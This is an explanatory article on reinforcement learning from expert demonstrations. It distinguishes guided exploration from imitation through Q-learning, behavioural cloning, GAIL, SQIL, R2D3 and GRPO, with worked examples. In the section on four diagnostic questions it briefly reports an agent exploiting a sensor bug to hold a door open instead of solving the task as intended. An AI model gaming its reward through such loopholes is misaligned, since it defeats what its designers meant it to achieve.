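# Expert demonstrations as a guide to an agent's own exploration, and how to tell guidance from imitation

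## Background: learning from reward, learning by copying, and rewards too rare to find

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number that scores how things went, and adjusts its behaviour so that the number tends to rise. A demonstration is a recorded attempt at the same task by an expert, who may be a person, another program or a stronger model.

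Demonstrations can help an agent in two ways. In imitation, the agent is trained to match what the expert did. In guided exploration, the demonstrations change what the agent tries, but it still learns from reward which behaviors to keep. The two are easy to confuse because an agent that picks up an object the way the expert did looks the same in either case. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how learning from reward and learning by copying work, and why each tends to fail on long tasks.

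### Agents, rewards and values

*Acme* (Hoffman, Shahriari and colleagues, 2020) describes the basic loop, in which the agent repeatedly makes an observation, chooses an action and receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into its next action. An episode is one run from a starting point to an end, such as one game or one attempt at stacking some blocks.

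The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of its future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Discounting therefore favours reaching rewards quickly. It also means that very distant rewards count for very little. At the same γ, a reward of 1 that is 1,000 steps away is worth about 0.00004.

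Many methods work by estimating the value of actions. The action value, or Q-value, Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent that knew these values for the best possible policy would need nothing else, since it could simply take the highest-valued action every time. Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan described in 1992, estimates them from experience. After each step, in which the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and landed in state s′, it applies this rule:

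$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\Big)$$

The result is a weighted average of the old estimate and a better-informed one, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action b. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves toward the better-informed one.

Suppose every value starts at zero, the only reward is a 1 for the last action of a long sequence, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The first success lifts the value of the last action from 0 to 0.5 and changes nothing else. On the second success the action before it rises to 0.225 (half of 0.9 × 0.5), and the last action rises to 0.75. News of the reward creeps backwards, one step per success. Before the first success, though, every term on the right-hand side is zero, and the rule leaves every value at zero however many millions of steps the agent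 takes. (For video games, which have far too many screens to list in a table, a neural network estimates the values. It starts from random numbers instead of zeros, but those carry no more information about where the reward is.)

The agent therefore has to find the reward by chance. It usually explores with an epsilon-greedy rule, taking the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − ε and an action chosen uniformly at random with probability ε. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, used an ε of 0.01 for a set of Atari video games, so about one decision in a hundred was random. This works well once the estimates are roughly right and need only occasional checking. But until the estimates contain some information about the reward, the action with the highest estimate is no better informed than a random one.

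### Why rare rewards defeat random trying

A sparse reward is one that arrives only after a long run of correct actions. In a task with ten choices in a row, two options each, where one wrong choice ends the episode, random play succeeds on average once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 episodes. With thirty choices, it succeeds once in 2³⁰, or about a billion. A simulator running a thousand episodes a second would take on average about one second to reach a success with ten choices, twelve days with thirty, and 35 years with forty.

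Researchers use this task as a test bed and call it the "blind cliff walk". In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) ran a standard reinforcement learning method on the task and found that training time grew exponentially with the number of steps.

Their main example, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, is less artificial. In the first room, the player has to get down a ladder, down a rope, down a second ladder, over a rolling skull and up a third ladder to reach a key, which gives the first points in the game. The chance of getting the key is the product of the chances of completing the five parts, so if each had a one in ten chance, the player would get the key one time in 100,000. Salimans and Chen put the actual rate for uniformly random play at about one reward in every half a million steps.

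Robotics has the same problem, often at a single step of a task. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, trained a simulated robot arm to lift a block to a target in the air. An existing method without demonstrations never learned the task. It could have learned from even occasional grasps, but random finger movements almost never produce one.

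More computing power helps little here, because each extra required choice multiplies the amount of exploration needed. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* reports that on some of the tasks DeepMind built for its R2D3 agent in 2019, competing methods did not succeed once in tens of billions of steps.

### Learning by copying, and where it goes wrong

If an expert can already do the task, the obvious shortcut is to skip the searching and copy. Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to do it. It treats the demonstrations as a set of worked examples, each pairing a situation with the action the expert took there, and trains the policy to predict the action. For a policy π that gives probabilities to actions, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is the average of

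$$-\log \pi(a_{\text{expert}} \mid s)$$

over the demonstrated situations. It is near zero when the policy gives the expert's action a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. For continuous actions, such as the movement of a gripper, Nair and colleagues use the squared distance between the policy's action and the expert's. Reward appears in neither formula. A cloned policy has no way of discovering that the expert took a detour.

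The more serious problem is that mistakes can compound. The training examples come only from situations the expert got into. A small mistake, such as a slightly misaligned grasp, puts the clone in a situation that no demonstration covers. Its next action is then likely to be worse, taking it even further from the situations in the demonstrations.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses a simple argument to show how much a clone can lose through its errors. Suppose the clone errs with probability δ at each step of a task H steps long, and never recovers after its first error. The first error falls at step t with probability δ(1 − δ)ᵗ⁻¹, and the clone then loses that step and all later ones, H − t + 1 in total. The expected loss is roughly δH²/2 when errors are rare. With δ = 0.001, the clone loses about 4.9 steps on average in a 100-step task and about 18.8 in a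 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. A clone that recovered immediately from every error would lose an average of 0.1 and 0.2 steps, respectively.

In the worst case, the agent never recovers from a mistake, and theorists have since argued about how much of the error is due to the length of the task. According to the review of earlier theory in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), when the agent chooses from a fixed set of actions, the error grows at most quadratically with length, and changing the loss function can remove the dependence on length altogether. For continuous actions, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with length even when the physical system being controlled is stable, though expert data with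 good coverage avoids this. Behavior cloning does better in practice than these worst cases suggest. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that policies trained on recorded human demonstrations have solved tasks that the competing reinforcement learning methods could not, and it advises first checking whether the demonstrations cover the situations the robot encounters.

The Atari experiments of Hester and colleagues put cloning and reward side by side. A human played each of 42 games a few times. The researchers then trained one agent only to predict the human's actions, one only on reward, and one with their own method, DQfD, which combines the two. Three of the games show how differently things can go:

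| Game | Human demonstrations | Cloning only | Reward only | Both (DQfD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 32,300 to 34,900 | 576.3 | 0.1 | 4,638.4 |
| Private Eye | 70,375 to 74,456 | 43,047.8 | 154.3 | 42,457.2 |
| Breakout | 17 to 79 | 3.5 | 275.0 | 308.1 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, a clone trained on five episodes of human play scored 576, though the human scored more than 30,000 points in each episode. An agent trained on reward alone scored almost nothing, as expected from the odds of reaching the first key by chance. In Breakout, where the player scores early and often by knocking out bricks with a ball, an agent trained on reward alone beat the human's best score several times over, while the clone barely functioned. Cloning sometimes does well, however. In Private Eye, the clone did slightly better than the combined method.

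Compounding error was not the only cause of the fall from 30,000 to 576. Hester and colleagues report that in most games the cloning network could not perfectly predict the human's actions even on the demonstrations it had trained on. They add that the human may have used information missing from the agent's input of four small greyscale frames. Five episodes is also very little data. Still, the clone did worse than its demonstrator in all 42 games.

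### Whose experience the agent learns from

Early Q-learning used each step of experience once, then discarded it. Modern versions keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which training draws examples, usually at random. Each entry records the state, the action, the reward, the next state and whether the episode ended there. The idea goes back to Lin in 1992, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes early Q-learning as the special case where the buffer holds one entry.

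Q-learning can use old experience because its target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), combines the reward received with the current estimate of the best next value, and does not depend on who chose action a or why. The experience could come from the agent's policy of an hour ago, a different program, or a person with a joystick. This kind of learning is called off-policy. An on-policy method learns from attempts that the current policy has just produced, so it has to gather new ones as the policy changes.

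An off-policy agent can treat a demonstration as more experience and put it straight into the buffer with its rewards. A single successful demonstration contains the reward that random play might not find in a billion episodes, and the value estimates can start to spread backwards from that reward to earlier steps. But the demonstrations contain no data on actions the expert never took, and the max in the formula includes those actions too. An arbitrary high guess for an untried action can therefore spread through the estimates until the agent tries the action and corrects the guess.

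### Rewarding a language model

Language models now learn from reward too, and they have the same problem. The policy is the model, an action is the next token (a word or piece of one), and an episode is a rollout, one complete attempt at a problem. In mathematics, the reward is typically 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, however good the reasoning was before the mistake.

The standard method in this line of work is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt should be expected to go. GRPO does without it. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the group's average reward serves as the yardstick. Each attempt i gets an advantage

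$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and training makes every token of an attempt with a positive advantage more likely, and every token of one with a negative advantage less likely. For the model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that learned from reward alone, DeepSeek used 16 attempts per problem and 32 problems per training step. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the mean is 0.25, each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

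If all 16 attempts are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes no update. (Practical versions add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The same happens when all 16 are right, but then the model has little left to learn from the problem.

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a group of G attempts contains both right and wrong answers as 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the model's probability of solving the problem on each attempt. With 16 attempts, a mixed group is practically certain at p = 0.5, but the chance falls to about 15% at p = 0.01 and about 1.6% at p = 0.001. At p = 0.001, the problem would have to come up about sixty times to produce one useful group on average, whereas DeepSeek's run went through its training problems 1.6 times.

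A pretrained language model is far from a random player, and most of its individual steps are sensible, but small error rates still compound over a long solution. If no error is recoverable, a solution of 300 steps, each right 98% of the time, is correct about once in 430 attempts. Models do go back and correct themselves, so the real figure can be much better. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, ran a model with 4 billion parameters 32 times on each problem of a standard mathematics training set, and on more than half of the problems it produced no correct answer. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls such problems the dead zone. On its own hard set, plain GRPO reached about 35% at pass@16, the probability that at least one of 16 attempts is correct.

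Whether a problem is in the dead zone depends partly on the model and the allowance. Qu and colleagues warn that a tight length limit can make an easy problem look impossible, because the model runs out of room before it reaches an answer. The model can also still change when a problem gives zero advantage, because other problems in the same batch update the shared weights. In one of Qu and colleagues' experiments, about 6% of the hard problems eventually yielded some reward under long ordinary training. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that many versions of GRPO include a second term, which pulls the model back towards an earlier copy of itself. On a group with no successes, only this term has any effect, and it can make the model slowly worse at hard problems.

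*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (r = −0.86) across training checkpoints between the model's performance and the share of problems on which every attempt failed. The correlation probably overstates the harm, because a weak model will fail more problems completely even if the missing updates aren't what keeps it weak.

An expert's written solution to one of these problems would contain what the model cannot find. But GRPO is an on-policy method, designed to train on attempts sampled from the model itself. The expert's solution may be text the model would almost never produce, so it can't simply be added to training the way a recorded game can be added to a replay buffer.

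## What separates guided exploration from imitation

An expert's recording can go into a replay buffer, a loss function or a language model's training text, but its location alone does not determine whether the agent copies it. Distinguishing guidance from copying requires narrower definitions than the field often uses. Li, Hutter and Krause (2025) point out in *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* that "imitation learning" and "learning from demonstrations" often serve as synonyms for methods that work differently. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives imitation learning the goal of using a few demonstrations to "accelerate or completely train" a robot, which is broad enough to include an agent that learns almost everything from reward.

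### Imitation: matching actions or matching visits

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) describes pure imitation. The learner gets samples of the expert's behaviour, cannot ask for more, and receives no reward signal, so its target has to come from the expert. There are two standard ways to define that target.

One is to match the expert's actions, as behavioural cloning does. In the notation of Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, cloning minimises

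$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

Here π_E is the expert's policy, ρ_E is how often the expert is in each state, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when the two are identical. Up to a constant, this expression is the cloning loss given earlier.

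The other target is the whole pattern of situations and actions that the expert's policy produces. Ho and Ermon express it through the occupancy measure,

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t=s\mid\pi)$$

which is the discounted number of times that policy π reaches state s and takes action a there. The learner minimises a distance between its own occupancy measure and the expert's. In Ho and Ermon's practical version, known as GAIL, a second network called the discriminator learns to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's. The learner then earns reward for pairs that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's.

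An imperfect learner can closely match the expert's actions in the states the expert visited, yet spend much of its time in other states. Suppose it has a 1% chance of slipping off the expert's route at every step and never gets back. In every state the expert visited, it picks the right action 99% of the time, so its cloning loss is only about 0.01. With γ = 0.99, its future totals 100 discounted steps. On average, 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50, are on the expert's route, and the other half are in states the expert never saw. The cloning loss leaves out those states, but the distance between occupancy measures includes them. Ghasemipour and colleagues compared both kinds of method on simulated control tasks and concluded that matching the visited states was the main reason GAIL-like methods beat cloning.

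A perfect learner would reach the same policy either way. Only one policy has any given occupancy measure, so a learner that matches the expert's measure exactly has the expert's policy. But the match must include actions as well as states. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) warns that matching the visited states alone does not in general produce the expert's behaviour. For example, an agent that walks clockwise round a ring-shaped corridor spends as much time in each spot as one that walks anticlockwise.

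### Guided exploration: the same reward, different experience

In guided exploration, the agent maximises the ordinary expected return,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where the rewards r_t come from the task. The expert appears nowhere in the formula. The demonstrations change the experience the agent learns from, by adding steps to the replay buffer, setting the states where episodes begin, or tilting the actions the agent tries. With unlimited exploration they would make no difference to which policy is best. They matter because a real agent's exploration is limited.

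*Behavioral Exploration* (2025) treats demonstrations as a prior over where to look. Covering a large environment evenly is wasteful, so the agent should explore within the range of behaviours the demonstrations span. Salimans and Chen use an even simpler method in Montezuma's Revenge. They start each episode from a state in a recorded game, at first close to the end, and the agent plays on from there for points. They prime the network's memory by running it through the stretch of recording just before that state, but they mask those steps out of the update, so the human's actions never become a training target.

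### Four questions to put to a method

Guided exploration and imitation can use similar algorithms but optimise different things. In *SQIL*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) fill a replay buffer with demonstrations, run a form of Q-learning, and draw half of each training sample from the expert and half from the agent. R2D3 also runs Q-learning on a mixture of the two. The two methods' objectives differ only in the rewards stored in the buffer. R2D3 uses the task's own rewards, while SQIL gives every demonstrated step a reward of 1 and every agent step a reward of 0, whatever happened in the environment. Reddy and colleagues classify SQIL as imitation, and they show that its training update is nearly the same as that of cloning with an added penalty.

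One difference is who chooses the actions during training. In cloning, the expert chose all of them, so there is no exploration to guide. A learner that chooses its own actions can still be imitating, as GAIL and SQIL learners are. A guide policy and the learner can also share an episode. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the guide chooses the opening actions and the learner chooses the rest. Each time the pair's performance passes a threshold, the guide chooses fewer of the actions.

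The most revealing of the four questions is what happens when the demonstration and the reward disagree. R2D3 provided an accidental example in a DeepMind task where a door stays open only while an object touches a sensor on the wall. The human demonstrators stacked two blocks so that one of them would rest against the sensor. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* reports that the agent instead found a bug that no demonstrator had used: pressing a block against the sensor in a precise way kept the sensor on after contact ended. SQIL would have stored this trick with a reward of 0, like everything else the agent did.

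Imitation and reward can conflict when a method optimises both at once. Dong, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Imitation Guidance*, trained a simulated robot hand to open a door. When training tied the policy to the demonstrations, performance repeatedly improved and then fell to zero, which they attribute to the mismatch between imitation and reward. They ran each method only three times, so it is hard to say how common the problem is.

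When the demonstrations are withdrawn, a guided agent can still learn from the task's reward, whereas GAIL loses its learning signal because its discriminator has no expert data to compare the learner with. By the end of Salimans and Chen's training, the agent starts from the beginning of the game and uses no recording. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) uses a large pretrained robot-control model as a teacher and switches it off permanently once the learner's reward improves steadily. The stated reason is that a teacher is most useful before the learner has found a productive way to explore, and a mediocre one can do harm afterwards.

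If a guided agent loses its demonstrations before it has learned anything from the reward, it goes back to trying actions at random, so its failure would not prove that it had been copying.

### Neighbouring ideas

Researchers who study how animals learn from one another have more precise terms for this kind of learning than machine learning researchers do. Suppose a learner watches an expert knock a ball off a high shelf with a stick, and the ball then opens a door to some food.

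| Notion | What the learner takes from the expert | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The movements | Swings the stick in the same way |
| Goal emulation | The aim of getting the ball down | Gets it down by any means, perhaps by shaking the shelf |
| Stimulus enhancement | Interest in the stick | Handles the stick and discovers its use by trial and error |
| Local enhancement | Interest in the shelf | Spends time near the shelf and tries things there |
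| Reward inference | An estimate of what the expert values | Pursues that, here or in another room |
| Guided exploration | Things to try | Tries the stick and keeps using it if food follows |

Goal emulation and guided exploration both let the learner choose its own means, but an emulator gets its goal from the expert, while a guided agent has a reward that doesn't depend on the expert. *Social transmission of tool use and tool manufacture in Goffin cockatoos* also distinguishes goal emulation from result emulation, in which the observer reproduces an outcome without necessarily attributing a goal to the demonstrator. A program trained to reproduce the last frame of a demonstration would be a result emulator.

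Guided exploration most closely resembles enhancement. *What's Special about Human Imitation* describes enhancement as a process that directs the observer's attention to an object or place, after which the observer learns by chance or trial and error. Demonstrations in a replay buffer provide more information, because they include actions and rewards as well as places.

In *Social learning through associative processes*, Lind, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2019) modelled an animal that has only reward-based learning and some inborn tendencies, such as approaching others. They argue that this is enough to explain both kinds of enhancement, emulation, and the copying of familiar actions. For example, black rats learn to open pine cones if their mother gives them access to partly open ones, but rats that meet only whole cones never learn. A partly open cone lets the rat start close to the reward, just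 as Salimans and Chen's agent starts near the end of a recorded game. Lind and colleagues also report a long-running dispute over whether words like "emulation" name distinct mechanisms or only describe observed behaviour. The same doubt applies to calling an artificial agent an imitator because of how it behaves.

Inferring a reward is different from copying, although one can lead to the other. In an experiment reported in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas, 2023), people watched two simulated agents collect coloured gems, then had to pick a direction without seeing where the gems were. Of the 72 participants, 63 followed the agent whose earlier choices suited their own scoring scheme. They had worked out what each agent valued and used that to decide whom to copy.

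In machine learning the boundary is less clear. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function from the expert's behaviour and then trains a policy on it. Ho and Ermon proved that if the estimate can be any function, with no penalty for complexity, the resulting policy has exactly the expert's occupancy measure, so the method imitates the expert indirectly. The estimate adds something when its form is restricted, or when the learner uses it in a setting where the expert's actions would no longer work.

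### Cases where behaviour cannot decide

If every episode starts from the same place and the expert's route is the only best one, the policy closest to the expert also has the highest return, so an observer can't tell from the finished agent's behaviour whether it learned by guided exploration or imitation. DeepMind's tasks for R2D3 partly avoid this problem by changing the shapes, colours and positions of objects in every episode. An agent can't solve these tasks by memorising a sequence of key presses, but one that cloned the expert's behaviour and generalised well could still be mistaken for a guided agent.

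Salimans and Chen report that much of their agent's play mirrors their recording, even though it was trained only to maximise the game score. The recording also served as a benchmark, because the starting point moved back only when at least 20% of attempts from there matched or beat the human's score. The agent finished with 74,500 points against the human's 71,500. It picked up extra diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, a feature of the game the researchers had not known about. These departures from the recording are informative because they earned points. Departures alone would prove little, since an agent that imitated the recording badly would make them too.

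An agent may also clone the expert first and then continue training on reward, which is a common recipe. Suppose the expert had a habit of pausing before each jump. If the pause barely reduces reward, further training puts little pressure on the agent to drop it, and it may remain as a leftover of imitation even after the rest of the policy has changed. Dong and colleagues note that an agent trained only on reward after cloning may instead lose the demonstrated behaviours, and that many methods keep an imitation term during this later training to prevent that. The four questions can therefore have different answers at different stages of one training run, and even for different habits of one agent.

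The hardest case is an agent that performs parts of the task but not in the demonstrated order, such as one that picks up the stick and raises it but never goes near the ball. *Social Learning in Horses* uses the term "program-level imitation" for copying a whole sequence of movements, which this agent is clearly not doing. It might still be a pure imitator. Li and colleagues describe descendants of GAIL whose discriminator sees only two to eight frames at a time and has no clock to align them with the recording. In principle, a policy could satisfy such a discriminator with the right snippets in the wrong order. An agent learning from reward could behave the same way if its value estimates for holding the stick rose before it learned what to do next. The stick-raising is therefore evidence that the demonstrations affected the agent, but it doesn't show how they did.

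### A difference in causes, and a matter of degree

Guided exploration differs from imitation in why the agent acts as it does, which shows in how it would have acted under a different reward. If the reward changes but the demonstrations stay the same, a guided agent that finds the new reward will follow it, while an imitator will behave as before because its training never used the reward.

Changing the demonstrations may not show whether an agent is imitating or being guided, because an imitator will take the new route it is shown and a guided agent may too. If two routes are equally good, the guided agent will probably settle on the one it was shown because it found the reward there first. If a better route requires a long and unusual series of actions, the guided agent may never try it.

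Between the extremes lie mixtures, and a toy example shows how they behave. Suppose a shortcut is worth 1 and the expert's route 0.9. Let q be the probability that the agent takes the expert's route, and add an imitation term to its objective, λ log q, where λ sets the strength. Training then maximises

$$1 - 0.1q + \lambda\log q$$

and the best q is λ/0.1, up to a limit of 1. At λ = 0.001 the agent takes the expert's route 1% of the time, at 0.05 half the time, and at 0.1 or more always. With no imitation term it always takes the shortcut, provided it has found it.

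Dong and colleagues combine reward and imitation differently. Their agent draws each training action from a bell curve. Reward sets the centre and imitation sets the spread, so the agent's random variation leans towards what the expert did. On the robot-hand tasks, the expert's influence also fades, to 37% of its original size after 30,000 steps and 5% after 90,000.

However, how closely an agent follows a demonstration is different from how much it copies the expert. In *Ergodic Imitation for Adaptive Exploration around Demonstrations*, Xu, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026) built a controller that can shift between tracking a demonstration and exploring around it, to help a robot that would otherwise get stuck. The controller's target still comes from the shape of the demonstrations, so the robot can move far from the expert's path while pursuing a target set entirely by the expert.

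There are reasonable arguments against drawing a sharp line between guided exploration and imitation. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) explains that matching the expert's distribution can be rewritten as a reinforcement learning problem, with a reward of log(ρ_E/ρ_π) for each state and action. The learning algorithm can use this reward like any other. In guided exploration, the demonstrations shape the final policy as well as the search, since agents often learn policies they would never have found without the expert.

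The source of the reward matters even when imitation is rewritten as reward maximisation. That rewritten reward is low for anything the expert rarely did, however well it works, and changing the task's own reward would not alter it. An imitator therefore inherits the expert's limits, but also the expert's way of doing the task, including parts that nobody thought to put into the task's reward. R2D3, by contrast, could use a broken sensor because nothing in its objective favoured the intended solution.

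The line between guided exploration and imitation can be quite sharp in a training objective, since anyone with the code can check whether the objective includes the task's reward, closeness to the expert, or both. DQfD, the combined method from the Atari experiments, includes both. For an agent like that, it is more useful to know how heavily the imitation term is weighted against the reward, and for how much of training it stays on, than to label the agent an "imitator" or an "explorer".

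## How a few demonstrations in the training data change what an agent tries

When DQfD behaves like the expert, either reward or imitation could be responsible. R2D3 is easier to reason about because expert data enters only through the batches of experience it learns from, and its objective has no term for matching the expert. The demonstrations therefore affect its behaviour only by changing the network that estimates how much reward each action will bring.

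### Inside R2D3

The name stands for Recurrent Replay Distributed DQN from Demonstrations. (DQN, or deep Q-network, is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table of values.) *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* describes an agent with 256 actors, which act in the environment, and one learner, which trains the network. Each actor has its own copy of the environment and follows the epsilon-greedy rule with its own fixed ε. The values range from 0.4 down to 0.4⁸, so the actor with the highest ε picks a random action two times in five, and the one with the lowest does so about once in 1,500. The actors don't receive the demonstrations. They send their experience to a shared replay buffer and get updated network weights after every 200 of the learner's updates.

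The demonstrations sit in a second buffer. Three people recorded 100 of them per task, using a keyboard and mouse mapped onto the agent's 46 actions, so the recordings have the same form as the agent's experience. Both buffers store 80-step fragments, each overlapping the next by 40 steps.

For each update, the learner assembles a batch of 32 fragments. It draws each one separately, from the demonstration buffer with probability ρ, the demo ratio, and otherwise from the buffer of the agent's own experience. Within each buffer, it favours the fragments on which the value estimates were most wrong. Separate buffers let the researchers set the share of demonstrations directly, which they could not do if the demonstrations were mixed with up to 500,000 of the agent's own entries.

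The network also needs a memory, because the agent sees the world in first person and much of what matters is behind it or round a corner. Memory complicates replay because a fragment from the middle of an episode starts when the agent already remembered something, and any memory saved at the time came from an older version of the network and may not suit the current one. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied this problem in R2D2, the agent on which DeepMind built R2D3, in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. R2D3 starts each fragment with a blank memory, runs the network through the first 40 steps to build up that memory (the "burn-in"), and trains only on the last 40. Anything that happened before the fragment began is lost. DeepMind suspects this is why R2D3 failed on the two tasks that demand the most memory.

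The training target for the value of the action at step t is

$$y_t=\sum_{k=0}^{4}\gamma^k r_{t+k}+\gamma^5\,Q_{\theta'}\big(s_{t+5},\,\arg\max_a Q_\theta(s_{t+5},a)\big)$$

where θ stands for the current network weights and θ′ for an older copy, which the learner refreshes every 400 updates. This differs from the basic Q-learning rule in two ways. It adds up five real rewards before falling back on an estimate, so news of a reward can travel back five steps per update instead of one. It also splits the work of the max between two networks: the current one picks the best next action and the older copy supplies its value. A single network would tend to pick exactly those actions whose values it overestimates. Hoffman and colleagues describe the split, called double Q-learning, as a way to combat this. The discount factor γ is 0.997, so a reward 500 steps away keeps 22% of its value.

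The learner applies the same formula to both kinds of fragment. With ρ = 0, the agent is R2D2. With ρ = 1, according to DeepMind's web summary of *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, the method becomes batch reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from the rewards in the recordings.

DeepMind very probably ran R2D3 without an imitation term, but DI-engine's *R2D3*, an open-source version, adds one, so anyone rerunning these experiments needs to know which version they have. The added term comes from DQfD and pushes the value of the expert's action above the values of other actions by a fixed margin. The original paper could suggest that R2D3 includes this term, because it says that R2D3 without memory and with a demo ratio of 1/4 corresponds to DQfD. But its description of the objective doesn't mention the term, and Hoffman and colleagues,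 who include R2D3's two lead authors, describe the agent as R2D2 with demonstrations mixed into its batches.

### One demonstration in a ten-step task

DeepMind concluded that the demonstrations guide the agent's own exploration, though it acknowledged that this is not obvious from the algorithm. A plausible explanation is that replaying a rewarded demonstration raises the estimated value of the steps that led to the reward, and the network gives similar values to similar situations. Because the agent picks high-valued actions, it would start doing some of what the expert did. When those actions fail, the agent's own experience would bring their values back down.

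One demonstration can change an agent's behaviour, even in a task small enough for a table of values. Suppose the agent must take ten correct actions in a row, with two options each time, to earn a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9, every value starts at zero, and the buffer holds one successful demonstration. The agent can replay the demonstration any number of times, so the values of its actions grow before the agent has ever succeeded. They settle at 1 for the last action, 0.9 for the one before it, and 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 for the first. The reward takes at least ten updates to reach the first action with one-step targets, and at least two with five-step targets.

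Every action outside the demonstration still has a value of zero, so a greedy agent retraces the demonstration from the start. At this point its behavior looks the same as a clone's. An actor with ε = 0.01 completes the demonstrated route in about 95% of its episodes, and one with ε = 0.4 in about 11%. Random play would complete it once in 1,024 episodes.

The expert may have missed a shortcut. Suppose the other first action leads to a six-action route with the same reward at the end, which makes it worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59 at the start. No demonstration takes this route, so its estimated value is zero and the greedy choice is still the long route. To find the shortcut, an actor must take the other first action at random, which has a probability of ε/2, and then guess five more actions correctly, because every estimate along the way is zero. The chance is ε/64 per episode, or once in 160 episodes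 at ε = 0.4, once in 6,400 at ε = 0.01, and once in about 98,000 for the R2D3 actor with the lowest ε.

One success is enough to put the shortcut in the buffer. The learner replays it just as it replayed the demonstration, and when the value of the shortcut's first step passes 0.39, the greedy agent switches to it. Since all the actors share one network, those that rarely act at random then take a route that only the more random ones were likely to find. A cloned policy doesn't learn from its own episodes, so a success on the shortcut wouldn't lead it to switch.

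The two kinds of learner also differ when the experts disagree. If nine experts took the long route and one took the shortcut, a clone that fitted the data perfectly would take the long route 90% of the time. The Q-learner would value the shortcut at 0.59 and take it from the beginning, because an action's value depends on the reward it leads to, not on how many experts chose it.

If the demonstrated route took 40 choices and the shortcut 30, though, an actor with ε = 0.4 would find the shortcut only about once in 2.7 billion episodes. The agent would probably retrace the demonstration for its entire training run, even without an imitation term. The agent also needs discounting to prefer the shorter route, because without it both routes would be worth 1. At R2D3's discount factor, the six-step and ten-step routes are worth 0.985 and 0.973, and errors in a neural network's estimates could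 easily hide a difference that small.

Hoffman and colleagues used Deep Sea, a standard exploration test similar to the chain without the shortcut. Only an unbroken run of correct actions leads to the reward, and a single demonstration was enough. In a version with random disturbances, where even the best policy sometimes fails, they supplied ten demonstrations for every unit of the environment's size and made a fifth of them failures.

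### When a network replaces the table

A table of values would be useless in DeepMind's tasks, because the tasks change in every episode and the exact situations in a demonstration never recur. The network has to assign roughly the same value to picking up a bat in a new room as it learned for picking up the bat in the recording. It evidently does this imperfectly, because R2D3 performs parts of its tasks long before it gets any reward, whereas the agent in the chain retraces the whole demonstration and collects the reward immediately.

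In DeepMind's experiments, agents trained without demonstrations (ρ = 0) never earned a positive reward on any of the eight tasks, while agents with demonstrations learned six of them and behaved differently from early in training. That is good evidence that the demonstrations caused the difference. But the experiments did not measure the agents' learned values, so the demonstrations might have helped in some other way, for instance by training the network to recognise bats and sensors. The idea that demonstrations change behaviour by changing those values is inferred from how Q-learning works, and the best evidence for the steps in between comes from other agents.

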